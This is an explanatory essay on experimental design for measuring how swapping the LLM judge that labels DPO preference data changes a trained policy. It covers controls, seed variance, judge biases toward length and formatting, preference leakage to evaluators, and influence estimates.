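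The starting model has its own biases. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma language models. They had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models tended to give higher scores to words about achievement and freedom, and Gemma-based models to words about love and friendship.

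To test whether the base model caused the difference, Christian and colleagues trained new Llama and Gemma reward models on identical preference data with identical settings. The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. In runs with different amounts of data, the two models needed roughly 100,000 preference pairs to come close together, and binarized UltraFeedback has only 61,135. A Qwen-based model still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Swapping a Llama-based reward model for a Gemma-based one can therefore change the labels even if both learned from the same human preferences. These tests used reward models and mostly one-word answers, so they don't show how large the inherited difference would be in a policy's ordinary answers.

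DPO policies also keep much of their starting model's behavior. Liu and colleagues prepared eleven copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model whose answers to political survey questions ranged from always matching the Republican majority to almost always matching the Democratic one. After DPO on an even mix of the two groups' opinions, the copies' answers stayed close to where they started. A policy's final political lean is therefore weak evidence about the judge that labeled its data.

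Both policies in a judge swap start from the same model, so that model's bias does not by itself make them differ, but it can change how much they differ. Suppose one judge's labels triple the odds that the model supports a position, and the other's leave them unchanged. The two policies end up 25 percentage points apart if the model starts at 50% support, but only about 6 points apart if it starts at 90%.

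### Two pools and two judges

An invented experiment shows how a judge's effect can depend on the responses. Judge A favors long answers, and length does not affect judge B's choices. The mixed pool contains both brief and very long responses from many models. The single-model pool contains several responses per prompt from one model, all of similar length. The table gives the average number of words per answer after training.

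| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed pool | 320 | 240 | 80 |
| Single-model pool | 230 | 210 | 20 |
| Pool effect | 90 | 30 | |

Judge A's taste has more to act on in the mixed pool, so changing the judge matters four times as much there.

Suppose one project used judge A and the mixed pool, and a later project used judge B and the single-model pool. Their policies' responses differ in length by 110 words. Changing the judge first shortens responses from 320 words to 240, and then changing the pool shortens them to 210, so the judge accounts for 80 of the 110 words, or 73%. Changing the pool first shortens them to 230, and then changing the judge shortens them to 210, so the judge accounts for only 20 words, or 18%. Both calculations are correct. Averaging them gives 45%, but this is an accounting convention, and a different pair of pools would produce another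 figure.

Even if the judge effect were 50 words in both pools, a percentage would be misleading because it depends on how much the pools differ. Those 50 words would be 45% of the total if the pools differed by 60 words, and 10% if they differed by 450. The experimenter can instead report the two judge effects, 80 and 20 words, and their difference of 60. Estimating that difference takes more runs than estimating either effect, because it includes the error from all four averages.

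Real judges may well behave differently on different pools, because some favor their own responses and others disfavor them. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored as about equally good. They compared how often a model chose its own answer in both presentation orders with how often it chose another model's answer in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answers 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3% of the time, against 42.2%. Swapping these two judges would probably reverse more labels in a pool that contains their own answers than in one that doesn't.

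### Controls

More training runs can rule out other explanations for the 80-word gap in the mixed pool. In the example, the two judges disagree on 20% of the pairs, and every run uses the same pairs.

| Labels | Average words per answer |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 200 |
| Judge A | 320 |
| Judge A, second pass | 314 |
| Judge A, 20% flipped at random | 284 |
| Judge A, every label reversed | 140 |
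| Judge B | 240 |

**Fixed pairs** rule out new texts as a cause of the gap.

**Several training seeds** show how much of the gap could come from luck in training. If single runs have a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two averages of $R$ runs each has a standard error of

$$s\sqrt{2/R}$$

*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points across three seeds. With a standard deviation of 0.4 points and three seeds per judge, the difference between two judges has a standard error of 0.33 points, so a gap much smaller than 0.7 points could easily be chance.

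Some measures vary far more. *CaveBench* (2026), a benchmark of physical reasoning, reports two runs of KTO, a method related to DPO, that differed only in their seed. They scored 35.0% and 41.5% on the same 200 questions about sequences of four events, yet both scored 14.5% on sequences of six. Two runs with SimPO both scored 57.2% overall but differed by two points on the four-event questions. The experimenter therefore needs to measure seed variation separately for each behavior. Repeating runs does not remove the sampling error from using few test prompts, which the earlier AlpacaEval calculation covers.

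**A second pass by the same judge** shows how much the judge's inconsistency alone changes the policy. In the example, it moves the average by 6 words, compared with 80 between judges. Some judges are quite inconsistent. In Yagubyan's experiment, an average of 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict, partly because the order of the responses varied. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of MT-Bench cases.

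A consistent judge can still be badly biased. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes judges that repeat their verdicts almost perfectly while strongly favoring whichever response comes first. Judging each pair again with the order reversed would reveal this bias, but repeating the same order would not.

Flipping labels at random separates the effect of weaker training from the effect of training toward a different preference. Judge B reverses 20% of judge A's labels. Flipping the same share at random shortens the answers from 320 words to 284, but using judge B's labels shortens them to 240, so the labels judge B reverses must have something in common that affects length.

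*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) shows how large this difference can be. It trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on HH-RLHF and measured its accuracy, which is how often it ranked the chosen response higher. Accuracy was 63.3% with the original labels. At the lowest flip rate tested, it was 62.3% after random flips and 51.7% after flips that depended on length. At the highest rate, it was 57.0% after random flips and 52.0% after length-dependent flips.

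Judges usually disagree more when two responses are close in quality, so a stricter control would also match the quality gap. The experimenter could group the pairs by judge A's score gap and, within each group, flip the same share of labels that judge B reversed.

Training on **reversed labels** tests whether relabeling this pool can change the behavior. If reversing every label hardly affected length, no judge could have had much effect by relabeling these pairs. Here, reversing Judge A's labels lowers the average length from 320 words to 140. The midpoint, 230, is 30 words above the starting model's average, so training on these texts seems to lengthen answers somewhat whatever the labels. Judge A's labels add about 90 words to that. This control can therefore reveal a tendency that both judges share, which the swap would miss. The split between the effects of the texts and the labels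 is approximate, since a starting model with a strong bias may respond more to one set of labels than to its opposite.

Training only on pairs where the two judges disagree makes the difference between the judges easier to detect, but exaggerates it. Their labels on those pairs are exact opposites, and the pairs they agree on are no longer there to reduce the difference.

Suppose the judges agree on 8,000 of 10,000 pairs, and the longer response wins half of those. On the other 2,000, judge A picks the longer response 1,400 times and judge B picks it 600 times. Judge A then picks the longer response in 54% of all pairs and judge B in 46%, compared with 70% and 30% on the disagreements alone. A policy that learned only this preference and fitted it fully would match the log-odds of the labels. The gap between the judges' log-odds is 0.32 in the full dataset and 1.69 on the disagreements, more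 than five times as large. Training only on the disagreements can therefore identify traits on which the judges differ, but the effect sizes don't apply to a policy trained on all the pairs.

### Evaluators that share the judge's taste

If GPT-4o labels one set of pairs and also evaluates the trained policies, it may reward the policy that learned its own preferences. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured a broader version of this problem in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each write responses to the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They fine-tuned copies of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate each set of responses, then had the three large models evaluate the fine-tuned models on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

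For two students $i$ and $j$, let $w_{ii}$ be student $i$'s win rate according to the model that taught it, and let $\bar w_i$ be the average of its win rates from both teachers. The leakage score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{ii}-\bar w_i}{\bar w_i}+\frac{w_{jj}-\bar w_j}{\bar w_j}\right)$$

A score of zero means that, on average, the teachers do not favor their own students. If a student's average win rate is 50%, a score of 20% means a 60% win rate from its own teacher and 40% from the other teacher.

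The leakage score averaged 23.6% over the two benchmarks for Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, and 27.9% for Qwen students. Students of GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no leakage (−0.1% and 1.7%), so the amount of leakage depends on which models the experimenter pairs.

Li and colleagues also tried evaluators that were related to the teachers but not the same models. The score was 8.9% with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which belong to the same series as the teachers, and 2.8% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which belong to older series. Switching to another model in the judge's family therefore reduces the overlap but does not always remove it.

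The closest test to a relabeling ablation used DPO. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned a Mistral model on human-written answers. They then sampled two responses to each prompt and had GPT-4o and Gemini choose between them, so these models contributed only labels. The leakage score fell to an average of 5.2%, with 7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2. A model apparently passes on much less of its recognizable style through labels than through its own texts.

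A score of 5.2% is also close to the measurement noise. The score was −2.7% when the student saw four example answers in its prompt without being trained on them. Repeating the DPO runs with several seeds would show whether leakage through labels is real. Even a small amount of leakage could decide a comparison between policies that differ by only a few points.

A related evaluator may still be right. If GPT-4o's labels favor thorough answers, the policy may become more thorough, and GPT-4o may score it higher for that reason. But the score then measures how well the policy learned GPT-4o's preferences, which people may not share. Using both judges as evaluators would reveal any disagreement between them, and human raters or an evaluator from an unrelated family could help resolve it. Having another model rewrite the answers to remove differences in style may also help. When Li and colleagues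 did this, the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) also tested 22 models as the fixed opponent on Arena-Hard and found that the choice of opponent affected model rankings about as much as the choice of evaluator. OpenAI's o3 beat every other model on about 500 of 750 prompts, so those prompts gave no information about which of the others was better. With o3 as the opponent, detecting a 55 to 45 preference between two models took an estimated 1,372 prompts because many comparisons ended in ties, compared with 617 if there were no ties. In a judge swap, the experimenter can avoid a fixed opponent by comparing the two policies directly.

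### Measuring each trait separately

Judges can differ in several preferences at once. Soumik made pairs in which one response was a much longer but no better version of the other. He also made pairs with the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, with headings, bullet points and bold text. The table shows how often each judge chose the longer or formatted response minus how often it chose the alternative, so 0 means no preference and 1 means it always chose the longer or formatted one. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

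| Judge | Preference for length | Preference for Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The length figures come from 50 pairs, so the small difference between GPT-4o and Claude may be chance, but the gap between Claude and Llama is much too large to be chance. If Claude replaced Llama as the judge, the policy might write shorter answers with more formatting. An evaluator that rewards both length and formatting could give the two policies the same win rate, even though a user would notice the difference immediately.

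*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a similar split among judges. The Skywork reward model had no bias toward longer responses, but the other three judges did. The paper warns that a judge's overall agreement with people can hide such differences.

Average length and the number of headings or bullet points are easy to calculate. Measuring refusals requires two sets of prompts, one harmful and one that only sounds harmful, because a policy that refuses everything would look perfect on the harmful set.

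The number of factual errors depends on answer length and refusals. If 5% of a policy's claims are wrong, an answer with 10 claims contains 0.5 errors on average and one with 16 claims contains 0.8. A judge that rewards length could therefore increase the errors per answer even if the share of wrong claims stays at 5%. A policy that refuses difficult questions may make fewer errors even if its answers to the other questions are no more accurate. Reporting errors per claim, errors per answer and the refusal rate together would distinguish these cases.

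### When retraining is worth the cost

Comparing labels is a quick way to choose which judges to test, but it can't show how strongly the policy will respond. Liu and colleagues found that, on opinion questions the training data covered, policies leaned further toward the majority opinion than the data did. This amplification was larger when training ended with DPO than when it ended with reinforcement learning.

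Influence estimates are a compromise. They use gradients to predict how a model would change if some training examples were relabeled or given more or less weight. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) uses them to find which of a non-expert's preference labels most help or harm a reward model's accuracy on an expert's labels. They could also identify which of judge B's reversed labels are likely to make a policy write longer responses or refuse more often.

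These estimates may not match the result of retraining. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a common type of influence estimate can measure something other than the effect of removing an example and retraining. Li, Zhao and colleagues found that their approximations became less accurate as the change to the training data grew. Reversing a fifth of the labels is a large change, so an estimate designed for small changes could be very inaccurate.

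Retraining is the usual standard for checking influence estimates, as *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) notes, but testing examples one at a time takes an enormous amount of compute. *LoRIF* (2026) needed 2,550 training runs to measure the effect of removing each of 50 examples with 50 seeds, even with a small language model and only 1,024 training sequences. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) found that the effect of one example is so small that it may show only after averaging many runs.

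Too few seeds can also make a good influence estimate look poor. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, studied a test that correlates predicted effects with the results of retraining on random subsets of the data. If $\lambda$ is the variance between seeds divided by the variance that the choice of subset causes, averaging $R$ seeds per subset multiplies the true correlation by

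$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

For a small image model, $\lambda$ was 3.43, so using a single seed would cut the measured correlation to less than half its true value. For GPT-2, $\lambda$ was 0.39, and a single seed would cut the correlation by only 15%. Vary and colleagues showed that two seeds per subset are enough to estimate the noise and correct for it, because an experimenter can average the variance between seeds over many subsets. In a judge swap, an experimenter could average it over all the label sets, as long as the variance is about the same for each.

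The effect of a judge swap is much easier to test than the effect of a single example because a swap changes thousands of labels at once. Two judges with three seeds each take six training runs. Adding a second pass, random flips and reversed labels brings the total to 15. Many research groups could afford this for a small policy trained on UltraFeedback, and the experiment measures the trained policy's behavior directly.

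The result still applies to only one pool, one starting model and one recipe. Feng and colleagues' experiments with hidden preferences show that changing $\beta$ alone can determine whether a policy acquires a trait. Once three seeds give a reasonably clear result, it may be better to use the next six runs to repeat the swap with another starting model or another $\beta$ than to add seeds to the same setup.
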